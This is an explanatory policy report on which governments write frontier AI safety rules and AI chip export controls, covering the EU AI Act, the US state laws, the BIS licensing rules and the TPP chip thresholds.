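# Which countries write the rules on frontier AI safety and AI exports, and how that group was formed

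## What it means for a country to write the rules

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Safety rules set out what the companies that build the most capable models must test, publish and report. Export rules limit who may buy the chips those models run on and the machines that make the chips. Both affect nearly every country, but few countries write either. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how states can regulate AI through its hardware, notes that mostly a handful of countries, concentrated in the Global North, regulate AI this way.

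The few countries that write the rules on AI safety are not quite the same as those that write the rules on AI exports. The European Union has a detailed safety law but makes few advanced chips. The Netherlands, an EU member, licenses the export of a machine that no other country can build.

### Frontier models, safety frameworks and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually want a more precise definition, and several have based theirs on compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs). California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth of the Californian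 figure, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk based on other criteria.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued when no publicly known model had reached it. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* records that the Trump administration revoked the order. The threshold now has legal force in the state.

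Frontier AI can also be defined by capability instead of compute. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a non-binding study by a China-based organisation with contributors from many countries, defines it by capability alone, sets no threshold, and includes agents and robots built on frontier models. The choice of definition affects who writes the rules. A company can usually tell before training starts whether a law with a compute threshold will cover its model, whereas coverage under a capability test depends heavily on who does the testing.

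A safety framework is a developer's published document saying which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set danger levels. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, follow and publish one. The risks it covers are single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Companies were publishing such documents before any legislature asked them to, as California's lawmakers acknowledge in the bill's findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from Google DeepMind, Amazon, NAVER of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. So when a country "writes" the safety rules, it may create the duty while companies still write much of the content, including the danger levels.

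An export control requires a government licence before an item, software or know-how may go to a given country or person, or for a given use. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces these rules for chips. In October 2022 it barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and it restricted the equipment and software China would need to make its own. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends these controls to chips in data centres outside China that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains.

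### How to estimate training compute

For a standard large language model the European Commission gives a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, about two while the model makes its prediction and about four while the training program works backwards to correct the error.

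Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes C ≈ 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is twelve times the EU threshold and 20% above California's.

The model in the example is only slightly over California's line. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, which for this model means anything from about 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁶. Every figure in that range is over the EU line, but the lower ones are under California's. The formula also assumes a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them. If the model in the example used a tenth, its compute would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the EU line and far below California's.

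A developer can also calculate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's worked examples assume that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. On those figures, the model above needs around 67 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for four weeks. The operations counted under safety laws and the chips counted under export rules are both measures of computing power, and a country that cannot obtain chips on that scale is unlikely to have many developers for a frontier safety law to cover.

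Much of rule-writing happens at the level of details such as what counts toward a model's compute total. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer throws away. It leaves out failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. Excluding the parent's training could keep some strong small models under the threshold. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but keeps it as the most suitable measure for now. It held a month's public consultation before issuing these guidelines and can amend or withdraw them when it sees fit, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the underlying law with final authority.

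### How an AI chip comes to exist

Firms such as Nvidia, Google and AMD design advanced AI chips with specialised and mostly American software. A foundry, a factory that makes chips other firms have designed, then builds the circuits on discs of silicon by adding thin films of material, printing a pattern on them and etching away the surplus. The leading foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. To print the finest patterns, it needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. The tools for coating the silicon before printing come almost entirely from two Japanese firms, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply this memory, and TSMC joins it to the processor in one package, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*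 (2026) describes. Each step can serve as a point of control because very few firms can perform it, and a government with legal power over one of them can refuse a licence for something the buyer cannot get elsewhere.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains why hardware is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters of chips draw enough electricity to be hard to hide. Chips can be counted, whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and the supply chain has few suppliers. Data and algorithms have few of these properties, since anyone with a copy can make another.

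Control over the chip supply chain is weaker at some steps than at others. Lin points out that design software and intellectual property move across borders more easily than machines do, and that China and several other countries already design their own chips. Control over lithography is also incomplete. The Chinese foundry SMIC reportedly used older deep-ultraviolet machines, which ASML and Nikon of Japan both make, to produce fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones.

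A country that hosts a point of control does not always decide where the output goes. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung, a South Korean company, shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US controls then almost entirely closed that market to Samsung. The US can do this through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment.

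### Four roles

Two things separate the governments involved: whether they drafted the text, and what they can do if they dislike it.

A rule-writer is a government or body that drafts a rule others must follow or copy, and can change it without their consent. The United States acted as one with its rule of November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits. The rule took effect on the day it was published and did not need those countries' agreement.

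The Netherlands is a co-writer, meaning a government that adopts its own version of another country's rule and keeps real power to refuse, delay or alter it. The Dutch government began limiting exports of chip-making machines in 2023 and later expanded the limits. The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand* reports that observers see them as part of a US policy to keep such technology from China, but Dutch officials still decide on the licences. When members of the US Congress proposed going further with the MATCH Act, the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. It is unclear how much that objection would matter if Congress passed the bill anyway.

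Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from the summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. That makes it a signatory, here meaning a government that endorses a text without having controlled its wording. Signatories get benefits such as a seat at the next meeting, but they cannot redraft the text alone, and signing rarely obliges them to do much.

The last category is the rule-taker, a government or firm bound in practice by a rule it neither drafted nor endorsed. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips going to Malaysia have needed a US licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A former Malaysian deputy trade minister predicted that the measure would depress demand for computing in the region's data centres, according to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). Three days before BIS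 released the rule, Malaysia's government said it was considering its own law to supervise data centres and the use of high-performance chips, though such a law would be an adjustment to a decision made in the United States.

A country can be a rule writer on AI safety and a rule taker on AI exports. Poland, as an EU member, voted on the AI Act, which binds American developers who want to sell in Europe. But in January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given the United States and 18 allies unrestricted access to advanced chips and put quotas on about 150 other countries, including Poland. Poland had no say in that rule or in the Trump administration's decision to rescind it that May, before it took effect.

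### The candidates

The United States is the most obvious candidate, and its rules come from both the federal government and the states. The federal government writes export controls, but Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that it has preferred to shield its companies from safety regulation. States have begun to write safety rules themselves. California's governor presented Senate Bill 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. China is the only other country with comparable weight in AI development. It has regulated public generative AI services since 2023 and has responded to US chip controls by limiting exports of raw materials for chip-making.

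The European Union has a claim to be a rule-writer because of the AI Act and the size of its market. The United Kingdom has passed no comparable law, but in 2023 it founded an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) with £100 million over two years. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are candidates because of what their firms make, and the Netherlands and Japan already have their own export controls on lithography machines.

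The remaining three are less certain cases. Singapore dominates the supply of one class of chip-assembly tool and hosts data centres, but it now falls under the same US licence requirement as Malaysia. The Gulf states have capital and a developer with a safety framework, G42, but they import their chips. India has favoured self-regulation and voluntary disclosure while setting up a safety institute and subsidising access to compute. Chatham House observes that many other governments in the Global South put access to AI infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules.

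### What the evidence can show

Legal texts are the best guide to whom a rule binds, but they are less reliable on who wrote it. The November 2026 chip rule carries the name of the Bureau of Industry and Security, but in its own press release the bureau credited the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Historical records and participants' accounts can fill that gap. Records can establish which government acted first and what it asked of the others, but an earlier rule did not necessarily cause a later one, and participants tend to remember their own part as larger than it was.

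Counts of members and signatories measure how widely a text has spread, not who influenced its wording. Scorecards also need to be read with caution. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries on 22 indicators and warned readers not to treat the result as a ranking or draw conclusions about countries it had left out. Economic measurements come closer to measuring power because they identify who could withhold something, but they don't show whether a government is willing to do so. They also go out of date. Lin's market shares, for example, are from about 2021.

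Disputes deserve more weight than their number suggests, because when the Dutch and American governments agree, outsiders can't tell whether the Netherlands is helping to write the rules or just following them. A disagreement shows whether the smaller country can hold out. The Dutch government rejected the US MATCH Act, which IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) attributes to concerns about sovereignty and the cost to ASML. This is some evidence that the Netherlands can hold out, though governments also object in public to rules they later accept. Studies of effects examine whether anyone else changed course because of a country's rules. The usual test case is the "Brussels effect", the tendency of other countries and companies to adopt EU standards, which Chatham House finds has yet to appear in AI. Such findings are always somewhat uncertain, because nobody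 can observe what other countries would have done without the EU's law.

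## Texts of the AI safety rules: who issued them and whom they bind

As of December 2026, the legislatures of the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have written most of the binding safety duties specifically for the most capable models. The US federal government asks developers to submit models for testing, partly through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but does not require it. China's binding rules cover generative AI services regardless of model size, and the United Kingdom has no statute specific to frontier AI.

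| Rule | Legal force in December 2026 | Threshold | Maximum penalty | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | In force; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher | Anyone who puts a model on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | No territorial clause |
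| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Models developed, deployed or operating in the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Same as California | Same as New York | Filing duty for large developers that deploy or operate a frontier model in the state |
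| US executive order of June 2026 and CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Classified test of hacking ability | None | None; the five companies with agreements are American |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Conduct abroad that affects Korean users or markets |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since 15 August 2023 | Any service offered to the public | Set by other laws; suspension of service | Regulators can have foreign services blocked |

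### The European Union

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, puts the start of the lower tier at 10²³ FLOP. Developers of models in that tier must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP or the Commission designates it, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

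The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a developer signs it. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that developers who don't sign can demonstrate compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews (2025) reported that it would still have to comply with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, but none of the leading Chinese developers.

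Under that chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a signatory writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. It also has to estimate when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and it must notify the Commission's AI Office. If its model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

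- two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption
- five days if there is a major breach of cybersecurity
- ten days if someone dies
- fifteen days if health, property or the environment is seriously harmed, or fundamental rights are infringed

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order developers to reduce risks and have models withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission describes these powers as a fallback for when its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers are not enough, so much of the enforcement may happen in private.

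It is less clear how many developers the systemic-risk duties should cover. The experts who led the drafting assumed five to fifteen. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for developers to contest the presumption. CSIS used Epoch AI's public estimates to count about eighteen models above the threshold in May 2026, three of which were also above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both counts are probably too low, since many developers no longer disclose how much compute they use.

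### California, New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, but New York's final law is mostly taken from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the earlier text.

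New York's new text follows California's SB 53 closely. Both laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and both list the same ten topics it must cover. These include how the company sets danger thresholds, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from using its models internally. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle these topics, but California does not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315, has the same framework clause and ten topics.

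All three laws also require a report on each new frontier model when it is released. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report, and must send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as the text in AGORA shows, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three cut this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

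A large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can sue. But the developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The three states therefore require developers to have a framework, while developers decide much of what it says.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance, and to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

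None of the three laws exempts foreign companies. New York's applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so it could cover a Chinese or French company with customers there. In practice, the thresholds exclude many foreign developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American legislators in January 2025 with R1, a strong model reportedly trained at low cost. R1 is built on V3, which by DeepSeek's own figures uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Under the Commission's formula, V3's training compute is 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

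New York's original bill had a second, lower threshold for models that learn from a larger model's output, but the final version dropped it. CSIS attributes the threshold to concern about DeepSeek. The EU could still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but New York would have to amend its law to cover one.

Congress could override all three states' laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal law that would impose similar duties on frontier developers and block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it, much of the states' approach would become national policy, and the states could no longer change it.

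### The US federal government

The executive order of June 2026 came after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered making developers submit such models for review before release, but the final order made submission voluntary.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, national security agencies are to work with CAISI on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the order encourages its developer to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Officials kept the benchmark secret because publishing it could reveal what the government knows about offensive hacking. As a result, a developer cannot work out in advance whether the order will cover its model.

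CAISI's testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are also voluntary, and it has no power to stop a release. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because the officials who know most about testing models lack the authority that less expert agencies have. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while officials put the order into effect. The federal government has compulsory powers under export law, which it used that same month to restrict foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

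### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep illegal content out of their output and use lawful training data. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm.

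These duties depend on who can use a model, not on how powerful it is. The measures cover a small public chatbot but not a far more capable model that a company uses only for its own research. They also do not require anything like a published safety framework.

China addresses catastrophic risks mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. Asia Society notes that it explicitly covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as the American laws do. But several ministries and security agencies divide responsibility for AI in China, and none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

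South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding but has very small penalties. The government's enforcement decree sets the compute threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as California's. The duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and has wide effects on people's safety or rights. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to incidents, and report to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea. The EU can fine even a small developer €15 million, more than 500 times South Korea's maximum, and the South Korean government has said that it will not collect fines for at least the first year.

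The United Kingdom can test frontier models only with their developers' cooperation, so its AI Security Institute's influence depends on that cooperation and on the institute's expertise. In July 2025, the EU Code's lead drafters praised the institute's hiring and remarked that it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

### How similar the rules are

CSIS compared nine documents in a study that runs to June 2026. Six were US state bills: SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, bills still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, and SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The others were the Code's safety chapter, the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal Anthropic published to influence legislators.

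Four measures appeared in all nine: a developer should have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risks it finds. CSIS calls these measures an emerging global baseline.

The sample is described as global but includes no Chinese or South Korean rule. The nine documents are also far from independent, because legislators in different states coordinated and borrowed each other's wording. Agreement among six state bills therefore counts for much less than agreement among six countries would. The comparison also gets some details wrong. It gives Illinois a typical reporting deadline of 15 days, but the bill sets 72 hours, and in one place it has SB 53 starting in January 2027, a year late.

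The EU is stricter than California on most points, but it asks developers to publish less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Signatories to the EU Code publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the AI Office learns far more than the public does.

The documents differ more in what they cover:

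- **Who has duties.** SB 1047 would have covered data centre operators and auditors as well as developers. The EU Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on developers, while SB 315 and the Michigan bill add some for auditors.
- **Which risks count.** The American bills cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits with little human control. Most also include a model escaping its developer's control. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.
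- **How much harm counts.** The current state bills define catastrophe as at least 50 to 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death.

If a chatbot's medical advice led to someone's death, the Code would require the developer to report it to the AI Office within ten days. California's SB 53 would probably not require a report, because it covers individual deaths only in certain cases, such as when a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it.

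CSIS also tracked what legislators removed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement. Legislators also dropped the RAISE Act's early ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. Independent evaluation was in New York's first draft and was added to SB 53 in July 2025, but neither final text includes it. The EU Code kept it, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for cases where the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The common core is therefore partly what remained after companies objected to other provisions.

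### Who first wrote the duty to publish a safety framework

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a safety policy that no law required. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September, matched levels of capability to the safeguards each would need and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December, rated models from low to critical risk in areas such as cybersecurity.

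Governments were already pressing companies to say more about safety, however. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments on testing and disclosure from seven developers. Before the Bletchley summit that November, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. In late October it also issued its own guide, which recommended setting capability thresholds in advance. Anthropic's policy had come out a month earlier and is, on the published record, the first full framework of this kind.

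The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced by the British and South Korean governments in Seoul in May 2024, made the practice a shared promise. Companies agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later:

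| Home country | Companies |
|---|---|
| United States (11) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| China (3) | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea (2) | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates (2) | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada (1) | Cohere |
| France (1) | Mistral AI |

Britain co-hosted the summit but has no company in the table, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company. The Chinese signatories made promises that go beyond anything in China's binding rules.

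The clause became part of two legal regimes in 2025. In July the EU Code made adopting a framework its first commitment. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading companies were already doing voluntarily, and CSIS reports that it found a great deal of alignment. In September SB 53 made publishing a framework compulsory and added fines for companies that depart from their own. SB 53 leaves out the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company must explain how it considers risk when it decides on a release, but the law does not require any particular decision.

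SB 53's findings credit developers with making safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and New York repeated the passage almost word for word. The legislators complained that not all developers disclosed enough. Companies wrote most of the substance of this clause before governments made it compulsory.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of who copied whom. The EU Code and SB 53 came out less than three months apart and contain much the same central duty. California might have taken it from the EU, but both could equally have taken it from the Seoul commitments or from the companies. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model and instead describes "coevolution", with many of the same experts and companies contributing in both places. That seems more likely than direct copying, though the texts alone don't show which happened.

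The evidence is better for the American states, because politicians said which laws theirs drew on. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes Hochul as saying that New York's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework". Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the other two states' laws. There is also one explicit link to Europe. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer meet one of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article that provides for codes of practice.

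Passing a law also does not show that it changed anything. Anthropic had been publishing a framework for more than two years when SB 53 took effect, and would presumably have continued without it. Duties that companies resisted would be a better test of legislators' power, and most of those were dropped. Illinois's annual audit may be an exception, since New York and California had both dropped similar requirements, but the Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously. It is therefore hard to say how much the legislators imposed and how much the companies had already accepted.

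## Texts of the export rules: whose licence is needed for what

Export rules are more clearly made by governments than safety rules are, because few companies would voluntarily refuse customers. Six governments license the exports that matter most for AI. The American rules have the widest reach because they cover many goods that foreign companies make outside the United States. China announced a similar rule in October 2025 and suspended it the following month.

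| Government | What needs a licence | Who decides | Goods made abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, chip-making equipment and software | BIS, with the State, Defense and Energy departments | Covers many of them |
| Netherlands | EUV and immersion lithography machines, some deposition and measuring tools | Foreign ministry | Not covered |
| Japan | 23 types of chip-making equipment, with later additions | Economy ministry | Not covered |
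| Taiwan | Strategic high-tech goods, with a list of restricted buyers | Economic affairs ministry | Not covered |
| South Korea | Strategic goods, plus "national core technologies" | Trade and industry ministry | Not covered |
| China | Rare earths, other minerals, listed technologies | Commerce ministry | Main rule suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### How the American system works

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of a defence bill. The Act lets the Commerce Department regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A transfer can be a change of use as well as a change of owner, which became important in 2026. The Act also exempts the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to propose a rule and invite comments before it takes effect. BIS's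 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip sales to China, cites this exemption and took effect on the day it was published.

An exporter has to answer five questions:

1. Does US law cover the item? It covers anything in the United States and anything American-made, wherever it is now. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American parts exceed a set share of their value, usually 25%, or if the foreign direct product rule applies.
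2. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory, 4A090 covers computers that contain those chips, and 3B001 covers chip-making equipment.
3. Where is it going, and where is the buyer's parent company based? Much depends on "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia.
4. Who will use it, and for what? An item that needs no licence for most customers may need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted organisations, or plans to make advanced chips with it.
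5. How will officials review the application? They may start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or no presumption at all, which BIS calls case-by-case review.

Chinese companies could get round the Entity List by buying through subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS tried to stop this with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed organisation and 25% by another would be covered. BIS suspended the rule that November during trade talks with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

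The foreign direct product rule is a set of rules, each covering its own products and buyers. The version for Huawei dates from 2020. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under this version. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and automotive software without US licences when Bosch had "knowledge" that Huawei or its affiliates would use them. The goods came from German plants, but major components of those plants were products of American technology or software. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS blamed a small compliance team without the expertise to deal with the new rule.

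Moving the last stage of production abroad does not necessarily remove the need for an American licence either. The American toolmaker Applied Materials shifted assembly and testing of some equipment to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. Its compliance staff concluded that the tools had become Korean products. BIS disagreed, and in February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the sales and the most the statute allows.

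BIS can also use an "is-informed" letter, rather than a published rule, to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item or customer. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was such a letter, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented.

### The chip formula

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

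TPP = T × b

Here T is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by b stops a manufacturer from gaining an advantage by quoting a speed for shorter, easier numbers. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The European Commission's compute examples use the chip's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, which gives nearly the same TPP (989 × 16 = 15,824). Nvidia's data sheet also lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a speed the chip reaches only when it can skip half the numbers in a calculation. BIS does not count this "sparse" speed. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is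 296 × 8 = 2,368.

The main limit, which BIS set in October 2022, is 4,800. The H100 is at more than three times that limit and the H20 is at about half. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule lists no change to it.

A company could try to avoid the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. BIS therefore added a second measure in 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is over the main limit if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower band of controlled chips covers those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. It misses the lower band by 32 points of TPP on the first test and by about 0.3 of density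 on the second, evidently because Nvidia designed it with these thresholds in mind.

| Chip | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

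Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data reaches the processor. It matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users, and TPP doesn't measure it. The H20 has a seventh of the H100's TPP but more bandwidth.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

In October 2022, BIS restricted chips only if they had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia's A100 was 4% over the TPP limit. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of the computing power that matters for AI. The same rules required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and restricted Americans from helping those factories. BIS defined advanced chips mainly as logic chips of the 16 or 14-nanometre generation or better, with separate limits for memory chips.

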